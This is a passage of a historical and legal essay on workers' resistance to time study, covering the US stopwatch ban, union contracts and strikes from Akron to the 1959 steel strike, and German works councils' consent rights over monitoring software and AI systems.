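Suppose twelve clerks in a Navy storehouse spend 480 hours in a week on 9,600 lines of orders. The statistical standard is 480 × 60 / 9,600 = 3 minutes a line. If they handle only 8,800 lines in the same hours the next week, they have done 8,800 × 3 / 60 = 440 hours' worth of work. Without timing any of them, their supervisor can report that they are 92 percent effective.

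A standard of this kind is easier on workers than Taylor's. It is based on what a whole group did over a long period, so it cannot be a pace that only one worker in five can keep up. Dewey conceded that past records do not show what the time "should be", which may be an advantage for the clerks. But a statistical standard can still become more demanding. If the clerks hurry one week and get through 10,200 lines, the average falls to about 2.8 minutes, and a manager who recalculates from the latest records raises the required pace. Workers therefore still have their old reason to hold back output.

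The Navy was measuring work in some such way before the pay clause lapsed. According to Dewey, the bureau that ran its supply stations realized during the Second World War that the stations could hardly tell how well they were working. At about the end of the war, the bureau started a Performance Evaluation Program to match staff to workload. In 1951 it replaced this with a program whose stated aims included getting rid of unnecessary personnel. In April 1948, two months before the clause lapsed, the Navy's construction bureau issued the 95-leaf *Manual of procedure, work measurement in public works offices* (1948). Whatever method the manual taught, the Navy could not then lawfully pay a supervisor to apply it with a stopwatch.

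Work measurement spread much faster after 1950. Dewey attributes this to Congress and the Budget Bureau, which now wanted agencies to justify their budgets by the amount of work they did. By 1968 a manager in Navy supply might face three overlapping systems. The end of the ban let agencies use stopwatches for this measurement but probably did not cause its spread.

The ban's effect on output is very uncertain, because the gains Crozier claimed at Watertown came partly from new cutting steel and better planning, which the Army could keep under the ban. Its effect on some workers is clearer, since machinists on bonus jobs lost their extra pay wherever the rider applied to the money for their work.

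### Standard times without a stopwatch

Statistical standards are rough, and a manager who wanted Taylor's precision might have found them a poor substitute for the stopwatch. By the 1940s he had a better one, called predetermined motion times. An analyst breaks the job into small movements, looks up the time for each in a printed table, and adds up the times, without having to time the worker.

Martin's *Standard Data from Work-Factor Predetermined Times* (1961) describes one of these systems. Between twelve and twenty-five engineers under Joseph Quick spent about three years in Philadelphia in the mid-1930s collecting the times for its table. An analyst looks up the time for a movement by the body part that moves, the distance, the control required, and the weight or resistance. The table covers movements too short for a stopwatch, which Martin thought could not accurately time anything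 under about 0.03 minutes, or two seconds.

Engineers first applied the system in 1938, at the RCA Victor plant in Camden, New Jersey. By about 1945, RCA had trained nearly 220 engineers to use it, in shops that employed roughly 10,000 people. The table appeared in a trade magazine that year.

Martin favored the method because it did away with pace rating. He thought Hoxie's criticism of the stopwatch was as valid in 1961 as in 1914, and he knew of no way to take the judgment out of rating. With predetermined times, two analysts can't disagree about whether a man was working at 110 or 120 percent. But Quick's engineers still had to decide what counted as a normal speed when they built the table. The analyst still decides which movements the job requires, and somebody still sets the allowance for rest. A worker may find these decisions harder to dispute, because engineers who had never seen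 him made the most important one, the normal speed, years earlier.

The rider would have posed little risk to an arsenal that used such a table, because the analyst carries no time-measuring device and the people whose movements went into the table were not the arsenal's employees. This does not show that arsenals used such tables. Dewey lists predetermined times among the techniques available to Navy managers in 1968, but the Navy's known substitutes for the stopwatch during the ban look much cruder.

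The bonus clause was harder to avoid because it applied to how managers used a standard time, whether the time came from a stopwatch or a table. It also broke the link between the standard and workers' pay, so there was no premium for beating the standard that managers could cut. Dewey noted that incentive pay was still uncommon in government in 1968, though by then civil service pay scales may have had more to do with that than the clause did.

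### Who got the benefit

As a law, the ban was easy to enforce and lasted a long time. A stopwatch is easy to see, so a molder could tell whether his foreman was breaking the rule without knowing anything about pace ratings or rest allowances, and without a seat on a committee. Enforcement cost almost nothing. Congress was still writing the pay clause into Navy budgets 32 years after the first such clause, and few of the protections that American workers won in that period lasted as long.

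The ban probably also stopped time study that managers would otherwise have done. An American supervisor who timed workers in a navy yard risked his pay, but Britain had no such ban. In December 1942, the minister of supply, Sir Andrew Duncan, told the House of Commons that Britain's state munitions works, the Royal Ordnance Factories, employed 109 men and 15 women on time and motion study (Hansard, 1942). A member named Mort asked whether they deserved to be called experts when their main qualification seemed to be that they could work a stopwatch. Duncan replied that his experience had satisfied him that such an organization was necessary. A staff of 124 is small for a national chain of munitions works, and the figure does not show how many workers they timed.

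The ban's major limitation was that it covered only government workers, who were a minority of American workers. The rider did not apply to private employers such as Charles Bedaux's clients. Employees at RCA Victor belonged to a national union but still worked to Quick's table.

Congress did not pay salaries at private companies, so it could not withhold them. But it bought from many of these companies and could have made fair treatment of their workers a condition of the purchase. James O'Connell, whose circular had helped start the campaign against Taylor in 1911, asked for something close to this in 1922, as president of the AFL's Metal Trades Department. He wanted government contracts to go only to firms whose conditions were as good as the government's own. The riders contained no such requirement, so a company making shells for the Army could still time its workers with stopwatches.

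## What did union contracts and work rules stop?

When Firestone cut its piece rates after a day of timing in 1913, the tire workers had no law to appeal to. They could only accept the new rates or stop work.

### Akron in 1913

About 300 of them walked out of the Firestone plant in Akron, Ohio, in February. By February 18 the strike had spread through the city's rubber factories and 14,000 people were out, according to Mulcahey's *Highlights 1913*, a chronology of the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW). The strike had begun without any union, but organizers from the IWW, a radical union that wanted to organize whole industries, came to Akron to lead it.

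*800 Per Cent and the Akron Strike* (Marcy, 1913) collected the strikers' stories for a socialist magazine. The strikers said the companies timed the fastest workers and set piece rates by their output. Women who glued hot-water bags could win a cash premium for making the most, and the record then became the basis for everyone's rate. An experienced woman could make 40 bags in ten hours at top speed, but could not keep that up. Leonard Gowin, who stuffed hard tires at another plant, said he earned about $4 a day in the summer of 1912 and about $2.50 that winter, although he was working harder.

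Stopwatch timing was probably only part of the cause. By Marcy's own account, a new machine made 112 small tires in ten hours, while a man working by hand made ten, and one factory had cut its tire builders from 510 to 112. Piece rates would have fallen after a change like that even without timing. The strikers did not separate the effects of timing from those of the machines. They asked for an end to piecework and to the "Taylor speeding-up system", along with an eight-hour day and raises of 20 to 25 percent.

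During the 1913 strike, Akron officials swore in 700 citizens as special police and gave them clubs and ax handles. Beatings and arrests soon weakened the IWW's hold on the strikers, and by March 31 the strike was over with no reported gains. Akron's rubber workers had lost before. Marcy reports that some eight years earlier burglars took the membership books from a union office in the city, and that every man who had joined then lost his job. After the 1913 strike, no organization in the plants was strong enough to check the next set of rates.

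### Strikes against Bedaux

British unions were better placed to resist the Bedaux system in the 1930s. Its bonus plan was easy to resent. A worker who did more than 60 Bs (Bedaux's units of work) in an hour earned a premium, but Bedaux recommended giving him only 75 percent of it and sharing the rest among supervisors and indirect workers. If his base wage was 12 pence an hour and he did 80 Bs, the extra 20 were worth 20/60 × 12 = 4 pence. He got 3 of those 4 pence, so he earned a quarter more pay for a third more work.

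In December 1931 workers at Wolsey, a hosiery maker in Leicester, went on strike against the Bedaux system for seven or eight weeks. Most of them were women. According to Ned Newitt's *The Bedaux Strike at Wolsey*, their union was not totally opposed to the system at first and had tried to remove the hardships it caused. About 3,000 workers from other factories joined the strike, and the East Midlands Oral History Archive's *Industrial Relations in the Hosiery Industry* says the strikers won. In 1934, 650 workers at a Manchester wire works went on strike for nine months. The Society for the Study of Labour History's *Manchester wiredrawers' strike, 1934* (2020) attributes the dispute to the timing of their jobs.

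The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, examined the B and concluded that nobody could scientifically measure physical and mental effort in one unit. As Kreis recounts in Nelson's collection, the TUC wanted its members to stop the system or, where they could not, to get it modified, which was the usual result. By the late 1930s unions had pushed the worker's share of the bonus from 75 to 100 percent, which in the example above raises his pay for an hour at 80 Bs from 15 pence to 16. The Socialist Party of Great Britain's *"Bedaux" and the Workers* complained that when workers resisted successfully, the engineers made an "investigation" and came back with a lower figure. The party took this as proof that the science was a sham, but the lower figure was also a concession that workers would have felt on the job.

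Bedaux's firm meanwhile took on roughly 200 British clients during the 1930s, including 27 in 1934, the year of the Manchester strike. *Taylorism, Worker Resistance and Industrial Relations in Sweden* describes how time study also kept spreading in Sweden, while workers' resistance to it pushed union leaders and employers' organizations into a series of national agreements in the 1940s.

### Engineers and unions make peace

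American unions had by then been on better terms with Taylor's followers for two decades. Taylor died in March 1915, and within a few years his followers formally endorsed the collective bargaining that he had thought unnecessary. They did so partly because, during the First World War, labor was scarce, strikes were expensive, and federal boards were telling employers to deal with their workers' representatives.

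Union membership fell from about 5 million in 1920 to about 3.6 million in 1923, as employers campaigned for shops without union contracts. AFL leaders wanted to be useful to employers who could manage without unions, so they offered help with efficiency. In 1925 the federation adopted the position that wages should rise with productivity, which gave it an interest in measuring productivity properly.

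*Between Craft and Class* (Haydu 1991) suggests another reason why unions settled for bargaining over pay. In the machine trades, complaints about who controlled the work tended to divide workers, because piecework and the splitting up of skilled jobs threatened trained machinists but gave laborers the chance of a better job. Both groups wanted higher wages. During the war, machinists in munitions towns such as Bridgeport, Connecticut, joined with less skilled workers to demand a share in running the shops. The movement failed, and Haydu describes the system that replaced it as one in which "management acts, and unions grieve."

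Nelson thinks the practical importance of the peace is unclear. Its fullest trial was in the clothing trade, where hundreds of small firms competed mainly on labor costs. Unions and honest employers both feared firms that paid less for the same garment, so both could gain from a common standard. In Cleveland, the women's garment union and the manufacturers' association agreed after the war to set production standards jointly. They hired an engineering firm to make the time studies, and the union had its own representative check them. Outside referees settled disputes. The employers also guaranteed about forty weeks of work a year and set money aside to pay for it, which addressed workers' old fear that working faster would put them out of a job.

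These arrangements gave the Cleveland workers information, a say before changes were introduced, and some expertise. But the plan covered only a few thousand people in one city, and it had ended by the early 1930s, when a slump made it impossible to promise steady work.

Joint study could also turn members against their own union. In the late 1920s, the union at the Naumkeag cotton mills in Salem, Massachusetts, agreed to joint research with management on how many looms a weaver could tend. The studies were more careful than any that managers would have done alone, but they still led to heavier assignments and fewer jobs. In 1933 the workers struck against the plan and left the union.

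### How a contract governed the pace of work

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers the right to organize and required employers to bargain with any union that a majority of their workers chose. Akron shows how much difference this made. In January 1936 Firestone put an unusually fast man among its tire builders. Wilson (1936), who openly sided with the workers, wrote that the aim was to demand more output from everyone and cut wages again. The tire builders sat down at their machines and won. The following year an eight-week strike brought the rubber workers' union its first contract with a major company. Time's *Strikes & Settlements* lists a 36-hour week and a promise to shorten hours before laying anyone off among the contract's terms.

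Firestone's managers could still time jobs, but they could no longer time a job one day and cut the rate the next without answering to anyone. Under a typical contract of the 1940s or 1950s, a dispute over a standard went through several stages. In the drilling example, the engineer rates the worker at 110 percent and sets a standard of 95 pieces an hour, and the workers on the job say they cannot meet it.

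Their steward, a worker the union has chosen to represent the department, starts by asking for the study. The law requires an employer to give a union the information it needs to bargain and to enforce the contract, and a federal appeals court applied this rule to time-study data in 1953. The steward can then see the elements, the readings, the pace rating and the allowance. In 1966 the same court upheld an order requiring Fafnir, a bearing maker, to let the union's own engineers make time studies in its plant.

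Many unions trained time-study stewards to read such records, and the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union set up its own engineering department in 1941. A trained steward would look for an element the engineer had left out, such as clearing chips from the drill, and would probably dispute the rating, the step that Pigage and Tucker say unions criticized most. If a second study put the man's pace at 120 percent, the standard would drop to 87 pieces an hour, and the union would have grounds to challenge the original standard.

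The steward files a written complaint, called a grievance. Managers and union officers discuss it at each level from the foreman up to the head of the plant. In the meantime, the worker normally has to try to meet the standard. If the two sides cannot agree, many contracts send the case to an arbitrator, an outsider both have accepted. He can rule only on whether the company kept to the contract, even if he thinks time study is a bad idea, and his decision binds both sides.

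Contracts often included one more rule, that a standard could not change unless the method, tools or materials did. It dealt with rate cutting directly, in a way that Taylor's appeals to employers never could. A worker who beat the standard by his own skill could now do so openly, since the company had no right to punish him for it. (Managers could get around the rule by making a series of small changes in the method and then restudying the whole job, and unions spent a good deal of time arguing over which changes were real.)

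The auto industry kept arbitrators out of disputes over the pace of work. At General Motors (GM), the United Auto Workers (UAW) gave up the right to strike over most matters while a contract was in force, but kept it for production standards. If a grievance about the pace of a job went through every stage without a settlement, the workers at that plant could lawfully strike. GM's managers did not want an outsider setting the speed of their lines, and the union wanted to keep its most effective means of resisting speed-up.

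The best-known use of this right was at Lordstown, Ohio. GM reorganized its assembly plant there in 1971 and cut jobs on a line that ran at about 100 cars an hour, or about 36 seconds a car for each worker. The workers struck for three weeks in March 1972. GM restored many of the jobs but did not slow the line, so more workers shared the work done in those 36 seconds.

The tightest limit on pace was probably in Akron. By the early 1940s the factories there paid piece rates, but nearly every man in the tire-band departments earned exactly $7.92 a day because the union held them all to the same output. One company wanted 169 bands a day from each man, but the union held the number to 143. Time's *Trouble in Akron*, which calls the practice "economic suicide", reports that the union worried a few men might not reach the higher figure and would earn less than the others.

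At the piece rate implied by those earnings, about 5.5 cents a band, a man who made 169 bands would have earned $9.36. The faster men were giving up as much as $1.44 a day to protect the slower ones and prevent a cut in the piece rate. Taylor had called this soldiering when workers did it in secret. The union had made it official, while the companies kept their stopwatches and piece rates.

Disputes over time study never really ended. Even in a period of labor peace, Time magazine called it a big troublemaker and said that one man with a stopwatch could halt a giant production process within an hour.

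### What American law leaves to management

Union contracts rest on a duty to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". This includes production standards and the pay attached to them, so an employer with a union may not impose new ones without bargaining. But if the two sides bargain in good faith and reach a deadlock, called an impasse, the employer may put its last offer into effect, and the union's remaining option is to strike. An American union thus has no equivalent of the German works council's legal right to refuse consent.

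It is less clear whether the duty to bargain extends to decisions about technology. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer had dismissed its maintenance workers at a California plant and given the work to a contractor to save money. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first, because the contractor's employees did the same work in the same place. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to keep the ruling narrow. He wrote that decisions such as investing in labor-saving machinery "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", and in his view the law did not require bargaining over them.

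The Court moved toward Stewart's position in *First National Maintenance* (1981). A cleaning contractor had ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home in a dispute over its fee and dismissed its 35 employees there. The justices held that the contractor did not have to bargain over that decision. For decisions that change the business itself, bargaining is required only if its benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the company. The contractor still had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay. In a footnote, the Court left open whether companies must bargain over automation.

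A union facing a new machine can therefore insist on discussing who will run it, at what pace and for what pay, and what happens to the people it replaces. It cannot count on a right to discuss whether the company should buy the machine. Many contracts limit the union further with a management-rights clause, in which the union accepts that the company will choose its own equipment and methods. Unions signed these clauses in exchange for something, usually money.

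### The steel strike of 1959

Unions sometimes won direct control over methods through work rules, which are contract terms or customs that fix crew sizes, who may do which job, or how the work proceeds. The most disputed example was section 2-B, a 1947 clause in the contracts between the big steel companies and the United Steelworkers. It protected "local working conditions", meaning each plant's established customs. If a furnace had always had a crew of eight, the company could not cut it to seven just because a manager had noticed that seven were enough.

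The company could, however, change a custom once it had changed the conditions that gave rise to it, and new equipment usually counted as such a change. Section 2-B therefore did little to keep new machines out of the mills, but it stopped managers from using fewer people to do the same work on the old ones, which is what a time-study man would normally recommend.

In 1959 the companies demanded freedom to change these customs. Many steelworkers had not been eager to strike over wages, but the threat to their crews united them, and on July 15 about 500,000 stopped work. They stayed out for 116 days, until the Supreme Court in November upheld a federal court order sending them back to the mills for eighty days. The companies settled in January 1960. The settlement gave the workers a raise and left section 2-B unchanged. It also set up a joint committee to study the question, but the committee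 changed nothing.

Section 2-B is among the strongest cases in American labor history of a lasting change in what managers do, because this clause in private contracts survived an all-out attempt by a major industry to remove it. But the strike did harm that neither side felt immediately. Steel users who could not wait bought abroad, and in 1959 the United States imported more steel than it exported for the first time in the century.

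### The longshore agreement of 1960

Dockworkers on the West Coast had work rules that were at least as restrictive, but they made the opposite choice. Since the 1930s their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had limited sling loads to 2,100 pounds for many cargoes, fixed the size of gangs, and required men to handle some cargo twice. A pallet that arrived by truck, for example, might have to be unloaded on the dock so that longshoremen could load it again.

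The union's president, Harry Bridges, saw that machines were coming and that the rules would be harder to defend every year. In October 1960 the union and the employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers use new machinery, drop unnecessary handling and cut gangs to the number of men the work required. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for the men, and no fully registered longshoreman would lose his job to the changes. If machines cut the work below a certain level, the fund would make up his pay to 35 hours a week. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years on the docks would collect $7,920. The employers also accepted that no individual should have to work harder, so the savings would have to come from methods and machines.

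Cargo grew so quickly in the 1960s that the men never needed the wage guarantee, and in 1966 they shared out the money set aside for it. Employers did well too. But the agreement protected only the fully registered men. Casual workers and longshoremen with a lower grade of registration had no share in the fund, although they would lose work first. Containers then cut the need for labor far more than either side had foreseen, and in 1971 the men began a strike that kept West Coast ports closed for 134 days. Disputes over automation continue in American ports.

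### What restrictive rules cost

Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity*, measured how much rules like these lowered productivity in the iron mines around the Great Lakes. Steel companies owned most of the mines, and the miners also belonged to the United Steelworkers. For about a century the mines had supplied the region's steel mills without foreign competition, because shipping ore from overseas cost too much. Then steel production in Europe and on the American coasts slumped between 1979 and 1982, ore prices fell, and Brazilian producers offered ore in Chicago for less than the local price. Neither the mines nor the union had caused the slump, so Schmitz could treat it much like an experiment and observe what changed under the threat of closure.

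Output per hour in the Minnesota mines showed little trend in the 1970s, but by 1987 it was 121 percent above its 1980 level. In Canada, it rose by 78 percent between 1981 and 1988. Schmitz examined the usual explanations and found each too small to account for the gains.

| Possible cause | What Schmitz found |
|---|---|
| The worst mines closed | This never accounted for more than 7 percent of the gain in Minnesota |
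| Mines shrank to their best deposits | Most surviving mines produced as much in the late 1980s as in 1980 |
| New technology | Investment was at record lows relative to output, and the steel industry modernized faster but gained less |
| Better workers | In Canada, hours fell 46 percent, and hours adjusted for age and education fell 43 percent |
| More materials and machinery per hour | Together these raised Canadian output per hour by about 22 percent |

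That left the rules on repair work. Before the crisis, a machine's operator could not tighten a bolt on it, change a fuse or jump-start it, and had to wait for the repair staff. They were divided into nearly thirty job classes, so a welder who found that a pipe needed disconnecting had to wait for a pipefitter. The mine paid for the extra people, the idle machine, and the fuel in furnaces and trucks that kept running meanwhile. This would explain why the mines also got more ore per unit of materials and equipment once they loosened the rules.

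At Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, managers estimated that they would need two fewer repairers for every five operators who took on simple upkeep. Repair work fell from more than half of all hours to about 28 percent, while total employment halved and output recovered. The Reserve mine closed in the crisis and reopened in 1990 without a union. Its output per hour reached about four times the 1980 level, compared with three times or less at the other mines. At Robe River, an Australian mine that was in no danger of closing, new owners abolished the old rules in July 1986, and output per hour tripled within five years.

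The evidence is good, but it doesn't show that work rules explain all of the gain that other causes don't. Schmitz could not measure how far each unionized mine had loosened its rules, because many of the changes were informal. Minntac's ratio also explains only part of the fall in repair jobs there. For every 100 workers before the crisis, 50 remained afterwards, and the number doing repairs fell from about 52 to about 14. Even if the other 36 had all taken on upkeep, saving two repair jobs for every five of them would account for only about 14 of the 38 lost. Merging the repair trades must have saved many more, but some of the gain may have come from people working harder. The industry's leading analyst said this of another mine in the 1990s, where owners got higher output partly by "simply expecting more from the people who were left". Wages had fallen sharply in the 1980s, so for the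 miners who kept their jobs, part of the improvement was speed-up.

### Who gained and who paid

While the rules lasted, they gave miners good pay and secure jobs, and few senior miners left even in the crisis. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) models the industry before the Brazilian threat as one in which companies and unions divided the profits that came from having no competitors. Steel buyers paid for this through the price of ore. Younger miners were eventually hurt too, because the mines had come to employ far more people than they needed and layoffs went largely by seniority.

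Schmitz doubts that the miners wanted the rules to make their days easier. Although idling workers might have benefited someone, the rules also idled machines, which benefited nobody, and both sides could have shared the savings from running them. He suggests that the two sides could not agree on how to split the money or did not trust each other to keep a bargain. The longshoremen's agreement makes this explanation plausible. Their employers paid into a fund every year and promised in writing that no fully registered longshoreman would lose his job, and with that security the men gave up rules they had defended for 25 years. No one made the miners such an offer while there was still plenty to share.

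None of these contracts stopped managers from timing or measuring work, but they did change pace, pay and crew size. The unions in Cleveland and the auto plants accepted time study and argued over the results, and British unions fought Bedaux's system hard but mostly got better terms. Steel and the iron mines are the nearest to exceptions, because the rules there kept managers from reassigning work for decades, a good part of what Taylor wanted managers to do. Even there, the companies could buy new machines, and in the mines the rules gave way once the owners could credibly threaten to close.

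The union's strength mattered more than the wording of the contract. Akron's rubber workers had much the same grievance in 1913 and 1936, but the results differed, mostly because by 1936 the workers had a union that could stop production and a law that made the company deal with it. Where workers had neither, managers set the pace alone. Unions represented about a third of American workers at their peak in the 1950s, and they now represent fewer than one in ten in private industry.

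## What can German works councils and worker directors block?

When an American union and an employer deadlock over a new work standard, the employer may impose it. German law gives many employees a stronger position through codetermination, the right of employees to share in management decisions. Employees can elect a works council, which deals with the running of their workplace, and in larger companies they also elect some board members. On certain matters, an employer must wait until the works council agrees or a panel with a neutral chair rules.

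### Did codetermination come out of the fight over Taylorism?

It did so only in small part, because the idea is older than Taylor's system. *Historical and Theoretical Origins of Codetermination in German Companies* begins its account of the arguments for workers' committees with Robert von Mohl, who died in 1875, three years before Taylor went to Midvale. In February 1849, a commission of the revolutionary parliament in Frankfurt proposed that every factory have a committee with the power to accept or reject the employer's rules. The parliament did not adopt the plan.

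*Works Council Movement in Germany* (Stern 1925), a bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes the workers' committees that existed before the First World War. Coal miners won the right to form them in 1889, in a strike for higher wages and shorter shifts. Other employers set them up to keep unions out, and August Bebel, the Social Democratic leader, denounced them as a tool for enslaving workers further.

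Unions later came to accept the committees, and the war let them demand more. Under union pressure, the government made committees compulsory in plants with 50 or more workers through the national service act of December 1916. According to the Hans Böckler Foundation, employers had to consult the committees but could still decide alone. In the revolution of November 1918, councils of workers and soldiers took control of several cities. Fearing something worse, employers signed an agreement with the unions that month that provided for the eight-hour day, union recognition and works councils.

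In February 1919 the new government said it did not intend to write workers' councils into the constitution, but general strikes made it reverse its position within two weeks. In January 1920 more than 100,000 people gathered outside the Reichstag. They thought the Works Council bill gave workers too little. Police fired on the crowd and killed 42 people. Days later, the Reichstag passed the Act by 250 votes to 63.

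Germany had a dispute over timing work before the First World War. Zimmermann (2015), in *Arbeiterschutz und Lebenswirklichkeit*, a study of Bosch in Stuttgart, describes managers timing each operation and cutting the pay for it as the times fell. People called the result "Boschtempo". Bosch had introduced the eight-hour day in 1906, and in 1912 it paid about 62 percent more than similar firms, but its pay rates kept changing and workers began refusing jobs. After the company dismissed two toolmakers on May 31, 1913, a strike shut the plant until mid-July. That November the company issued work rules that banned handing out leaflets. It reorganized all its production on Taylor's principles in the 1920s, when it already had works councils.

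The act of 1920 did address the kind of grievance that had caused trouble at Bosch. It directed councils to cooperate in introducing new work methods and, where no union agreement covered the matter, in setting piece rates. Stern quotes the council chairman at a Kassel locomotive works as saying in 1922 that council members worked out piece rates with the foremen. But the act also directed councils to help raise output, and one in Hagen posted a notice threatening to fine anyone who came late or went to the washroom before closing time. Disputes over piece rates helped decide what the councils would discuss, but Germany had councils because of the war and the revolution.

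Judges and employers weakened the councils during the 1920s, and the Nazis abolished them. The second start, after 1945, had even less to do with time study. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the Allies blamed the owners of heavy industry for financing Hitler and arming Germany, and wanted to break their power. In 1948 an Allied statute gave workers half the board seats in large coal, iron and steel firms. The unions dropped their demand for nationalization and asked for the same arrangement everywhere.

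Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's compromise of 1950–51 kept equal representation in coal and steel but did not extend it to other industries, according to *Works Constitution Act* from German History in Documents and Images. The Works Constitution Act of 1952 brought works councils back nationally but separated them from the unions, which saw this as a defeat. A new act in 1972 strengthened the councils and gave them a say over devices that monitor employees, a right that Bosch's workers could have used in 1913.

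### Information, consultation and consent

The *Works Constitution Act* (Federal Ministry of Justice, 2001), which is still in force, gives works councils rights of very different strength. Employers only have to tell the council about some plans or discuss them with it, but they need its consent for others.

| Matter | What the employer must do | If the council still objects |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment or work methods, including AI (section 90) | Inform the council early and consult it | The employer may go ahead |
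| Dismissals (section 102) | Hear the council first, or the dismissal is void | The employer may usually go ahead |
| Closures and major reorganizations (sections 111–112) | Negotiate | The employer may go ahead, but the council can force a plan to compensate employees |
| Hiring and transfers in companies with more than 20 voters (section 99) | Obtain consent | The council needs one of six listed grounds, and a court can overrule it |
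| Criteria for assessing staff and guidelines for selecting them (sections 94–95) | Obtain consent | A conciliation committee decides |
| Fourteen "social matters" (section 87) | Obtain consent | A conciliation committee decides |

An insurance company that wants to replace fifty clerks with software therefore has to explain the plan and listen to objections, and it may have to pay for a compensation plan, but the works council cannot forbid the purchase. In this respect German law is closer to the American cases on automation than its reputation suggests.

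The council has most power over ordinary management under Section 87. The section's list includes conduct rules, the start and end of the working day, temporary overtime, leave schedules, accident prevention and, since 2021, the arrangements for mobile work. Items 6 (monitoring), 10 (methods of pay) and 11 (piece rates and bonuses) bear directly on Taylor's technique.

Under no. 10 the employer needs consent to introduce a new pay method, for example to move from hourly wages to a bonus plan like the one at Watertown. No. 11 covers the rates themselves, including what the English text calls "cash coefficients", meaning the money paid for each standard minute. In a piecework system of this type,

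hourly pay = pieces an hour × standard time per piece × money per minute

If the company in the drilling example pays €0.30 a minute, a worker who makes 100 pieces an hour earns 100 × 0.6325 × €0.30 = €18.98 if the engineer rated the man he timed at 110 percent, and 100 × 0.69 × €0.30 = €20.70 if he rated him at 120 percent. The council has a say over both the standard time and the money per minute, so it can dispute the engineer's pace rating.

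The act limits these powers to protect the unions' role. Section 87 applies only where no law or collective agreement settles the matter. A works agreement, the binding written contract between employer and council, may not set pay that unions normally negotiate. A council can argue about how a company pays its people, but mostly not about general wage levels.

### Why the courts read no. 6 broadly

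Under no. 6 an employer needs the works council's consent to bring in or use any technical equipment "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labor Court, Germany's highest court for employment cases, reads this broadly. A literal reading would cover a camera over a workbench but perhaps not a program bought to plan deliveries. In an early case, in 1975, the court decided that a device needs only to be objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The case concerned devices that recorded when machines ran and stopped, and so also showed what the operator was doing.

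The court has since applied no. 6 to ordinary software. Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms, lists an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet, a Twitter account and a Facebook page where visitors could post comments about the staff. Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021) concludes that the right covers most software.

In its Facebook ruling, the court said the right is meant to protect employees from technical monitoring that invades their personal rights without good reason. A test of the employer's intention would serve that purpose poorly, because workers could rarely prove what a manager had in mind, and he might change his mind once the records existed. The weak point, as Ius Laboris says, is that the court does not weigh the employer's interests against the employees' when it decides whether the right applies. A spreadsheet of absences is therefore treated the same as a system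 that ranks every worker by the minute. Luther, a German law firm, complains that some councils obstruct software simply to exercise the right.

In 1994 the Federal Labor Court held that timing workers with an ordinary stopwatch did not require the works council's consent under no. 6, because the person holding the watch does the monitoring. An employer who pays by the hour and wants times only for planning could probably time workers with a stopwatch after informing and consulting the council, but would need its consent to collect the same times with software. The American rider did nearly the opposite. It stopped supervisors from using a stopwatch but left managers free to work out standards from job records. The German rule is more useful today because most employers who want task times will get them from software.

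The right is defensive. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* gives the example of electronic time recording, where the council has a say in the form of the system if the employer decides to introduce one.

### What happens when the council refuses

Either side may call in the conciliation committee on any matter in section 87, and the committee can approve a system over the works council's objection. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a guide for employers, calls the council's consent a veto, which is accurate only until someone calls in the committee.

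Suppose the manager of a warehouse with 300 employees wants software that uses their hand scanners to record how long each person takes over each order. A workplace of that size elects a council of nine. The manager must tell the council about the plan in good time and supply the documents. Even if he only wants to schedule shifts better, no. 6 applies because the software can show who is slow.

A council that wants to know what the software does with the data can normally hire an outside expert only if it needs one, and employers often dispute the need. Since June 2021 the act has presumed the need whenever a council must assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council does not have to argue the point if the program uses machine learning to predict how long each order should take. The council still has to agree on the details with the employer, who pays. No warehouse worker could check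 a vendor's model the way one of Watertown's molders, who owned a watch and knew the work, could check Merrick's result. Even an expert may learn little. Brenscheidt notes that councils depend on what the employer discloses and that vendors may not reveal a system's workings even to the employer. *Co-determining Algorithmic Management and Artificial intelligence at work?* (Wotschack, Butollo and colleagues, 2023) reported that researchers still knew little about how councils were using the new right.

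If the council refuses and the manager switches the software on anyway, the council can ask a labor court for an injunction. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns employers that a court may block the rollout or suspend a system already in use until they have completed the procedure. The court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. It enforces the requirement to reach agreement first and does not judge whether the software is a good idea.

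The manager then calls for the conciliation committee. He and the council each appoint the same number of members, say three, and try to agree on an independent chair. If they fail, the labor court appoints one. After a hearing, the six members vote without the chair and, as expected, split three to three. They discuss the matter again, and then the chair votes too. The chair might side with the employer on having the software and with the council on most of the conditions. Managers would see times only for teams of eight or more, the system would delete the records after four weeks, and nobody could use them for discipline. If the employer's members accept this as better than nothing, the proposal passes four to three.

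The award has the force of an agreement between the two sides. Either may go to court within two weeks, but only on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers. Neither can escape by staying away, because the chair and the members who do turn up may decide without the others. The council also gives something up for this procedure, since the act forbids it to organize a strike. (Unions may still strike over a collective agreement.)

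The delay gives the council leverage because the warehouse manager, unlike an American employer at an impasse, must keep the software off until the committee has ruled. The employer also pays the committee's costs, including the fees of its chair and outside members. The wait and the expense give the manager a reason to settle early and to accept conditions he dislikes.

The employer may cancel the works agreement at three months' notice, but on matters that the committee can decide, the agreement's terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. If the employer later wants to pay bonuses based on the recorded times, he needs the works council's consent again, under nos. 10 and 11.

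Compliance is the hardest thing to secure. At a German food-delivery company that Wotschack and colleagues studied, managers said they did not use tracking data to judge individual couriers, but the works council believed supervisors used it informally.

### What worker directors can block

Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives and takes part in major decisions. Worker directors sit on the supervisory board. Employees elect a third of its members in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where the shareholders have a tie-breaking vote (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*).

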